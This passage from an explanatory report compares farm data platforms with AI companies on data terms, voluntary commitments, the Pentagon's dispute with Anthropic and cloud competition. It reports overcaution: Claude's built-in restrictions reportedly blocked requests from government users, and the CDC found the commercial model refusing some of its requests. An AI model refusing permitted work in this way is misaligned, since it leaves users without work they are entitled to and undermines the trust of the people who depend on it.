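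Consumers get weaker terms from the same AI companies. OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it use people's content to develop and improve its services. Anthropic trains on consumers' chats unless they turn this off, according to Terms.Law, a site that compares AI companies' contracts. ConductAtlas reports that even then, Anthropic may train on material that a user gives feedback on or that its systems flag for safety review. A small firm whose staff use personal accounts may therefore be closer to a farmer's position than to a large company's.

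AI companies can do without training on business data because their general models learn mostly from other sources, such as websites and books. Farm platforms have no comparable substitute for field records. Deere could not have trained See & Spray to recognise weeds between crop rows without images of fields. Large businesses also have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to read the terms, so an AI company that insisted on training on their data would lose sales. The contracts alone don't show which of these reasons matters more.

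Farming is a closer comparison for AI products built for one industry. A company that sells software for reading medical scans or predicting machine failures needs records of scans or failures, and its customers may be the only source. Those customers may not get the terms OpenAI offers.

Writers and publishers have a stronger right over their raw data than farmers do, because copyright protects books but not yield maps, and they have tested what that right can achieve. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any models or give the writers and publishers a claim on them. The judge had earlier ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies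 was not.

A regulator can sometimes go further. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed from users' photos. The case depended on deception, so it doesn't give data owners a general right over models. But it suggests that a farm platform could have to delete its models if it trained them on customers' records after promising not to.

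### Did AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models can do. As with the farm data principles, no one was assigned to check whether the companies complied.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

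The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The results varied just as much between commitments:

| What the companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe their models' capabilities | All 16 met the indicator |
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% average for the commitment |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% average for the commitment |
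| Share information with government | Two companies met the indicator |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company met the indicator |

The companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that describing a model's capabilities also helps to sell it. The score for labelling was high partly because half the companies made no image or audio models and got full marks anyway.

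Security was the weakest area. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies met none of the three indicators and the three best met two each. If the other two met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

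A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show that the commitments led companies to disclose more. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum's members include some of the richest companies in the sample, which might have published as much without any commitment.

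The evidence from AI does not establish that voluntary pledges improve disclosure, but it supports the point that outsiders can't tell whether companies kept a promise unless the companies have to report on it. This also applies to farming. The farm data seal did better here than the White House commitments because an administrator checked the companies' published answers. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, such as a public report six months after a company makes a commitment.

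An ordinary contract can also make a service easier to check. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* let customers benchmark its services and publish the results, as long as they explain how to repeat the test and let Google test the customers' products in return. By contrast, Climate's 2016 terms for US farmers prohibited competitive comparisons.

The White House commitments are a poor test of whether pledges shift power to customers, because they mostly concerned dangers to the public. A company could have kept all eight without giving its business customers any new rights over their data. The politics also differed from the farm case, because AI companies made their promises to a government, under intense public attention. A little over two years later, in September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. The first US farm data law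 took more than eleven years.

### What the Pentagon dispute adds

A tractor maker that can remotely update or lock a machine keeps some control over it after the sale. The Deere repair order leaves that power largely intact. In 2026, the US Department of Defense accused Anthropic of having similar power over military AI.

Anthropic had supplied the Defense Department with a special version of Claude, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. After months of talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

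A department memorandum from March warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, which is essentially the worry farmers have about remote locks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the facts did not support the warning. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The company also could not see what users typed. To change the model, it had to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

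Lin struck down one of the two designations in August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that the company had a back door into the system.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

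The record in the California case describes one such refusal. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

The two courts applied different laws, but their findings about the technology are compatible. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it had shaped what the model would refuse to do during training. Limp mode on farm machines is similar, because the manufacturer sets its rules at the factory. To know how much control a supplier keeps, a buyer therefore has to ask what the product will refuse to do and whether the supplier can access it later.

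The appeals court's ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Most businesses depend more on their AI supplier than the Pentagon did, because they use models that run on the supplier's servers. The commercial version of Anthropic's model, for example, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The supplier can also withdraw a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. A business can instead download a model with publicly available weights and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't change it. Farmers have no similar way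 to get a combine without its maker's software.

### Who can leave, and how fast

The Pentagon had far more power over its supplier Anthropic than a farmer has over Deere. Even before the dispute, it had negotiated a usage policy with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers accept, which allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

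After the designation, the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

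A farmer who has just bought a $500,000 combine can't follow that advice. Farm machines can last for decades, so a farmer may depend on the maker's software long after the maker has lost interest in updating it. Better AI models replace old ones within a few years, and customers expect to switch. Control after the sale matters most when a product is expensive and lasts a long time, which suggests the farm case is a closer guide to cars, medical scanners and factory robots than to chatbots.

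Changing AI suppliers is still disruptive. Trade associations for government contractors told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the actions against Anthropic had thrown workflows "into disarray" and that some members had to re-engineer their products. Switching will probably become more disruptive as companies build more of their work around a particular model's agents.

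The supplier's aims in this dispute also differed from those in the farm cases. Farmers accused Deere of restricting software to sell more repairs and parts. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Keeping its restrictions on these uses put billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue at risk. Restrictions can also protect people other than the buyer and seller, as emission controls on tractors do.

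### Cloud companies and AI developers

Sauvagerd and colleagues found that farming platforms strengthen established companies. A similar pattern exists in cloud computing, the rented computing power that most AI developers use to train and run their models.

In its final report on the UK cloud market in July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of customer spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition by charging more for some of its software, such as Windows Server, when customers ran it on a competitor's cloud. Microsoft thus used its strength in business software to help its cloud service, much as a combine maker's sales help its data platform.

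In January 2025, an FTC staff report examined the next step, from cloud to AI, through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' equity or revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. In return, the developers got money and computing power, but they had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that others lacked. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

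Merger law is hard to apply to these partnerships. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had material influence over the company but did not control it. Farm platforms raise the same difficulty, since Deere and Bayer connected theirs by contract.

Authorities have also acted on how AI products reach users. In September 2025 a US court barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, partly to stop its dominance in search from carrying over into AI. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had broken competition rules by shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. A combine that sends its data to Deere by default raises a similar question, because in each case the established company controls the route a competitor would use to reach customers.

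The parallel does not hold for the companies that make AI models. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, became leading AI developers without first dominating an older market. No farm platform company rose this way. The developers have also gained some independence from any single cloud provider. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by late 2025 it had given up even its right of first refusal on new computing contracts, and OpenAI had signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. Anthropic buys computing power from several large cloud companies.

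This independence is limited because the developers still buy most of their computing power from a few very large companies. But a cloud company can't shut out a developer as easily if other cloud companies want that developer's business, while a software firm that needs harvest data from Deere combines has no other supplier.

Farm platforms rely on the same cloud companies, so their owners also depend on suppliers, but on better terms than their own customers do. Deere can replace the language model behind its JD assistant, while a farmer who replaces Deere has to move years of records and perhaps buy another machine.

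### Could binding rules help the largest companies?

One argument against copying the European approach in other industries is that rules cost small companies more per customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a data law costs any provider $500,000 a year. A company with 100,000 customers pays $5 per customer, while a start-up with 500 customers pays $1,000. A law meant to weaken the large company could therefore drive its smaller competitors out of the market.

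The effects of the EU's privacy law give this argument some support. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers, such as advertising companies. In the week after the law took effect in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

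That study concerned a law restricting the use of personal data. A rule that makes companies share data could have the opposite effect on competition, because it would give small companies records they could not otherwise get. The EU Data Act also exempts most small manufacturers from having to share data and limits what small businesses pay for it.

Its rules on leaving a cloud service help customers but burden small providers. Google Cloud's terms for customers in the European Economic Area set out a process that normally takes 74 days, with no switching charges and help from a support agent. Google can extend this period if the move isn't technically feasible in time. Customers can export their data, settings and applications, but not Google's trade secrets or the data about how its own systems run. A small cloud company has to offer a similar service with far fewer staff.

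Opponents of new rules can also point to the no-training clauses in AI contracts, which companies adopted largely because business customers wanted them. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can work across countries with different laws. Competition seems to have protected large businesses' data fairly well. It has done less for consumers, who generally have to opt out of training, and less still for farmers, who often can't opt out.
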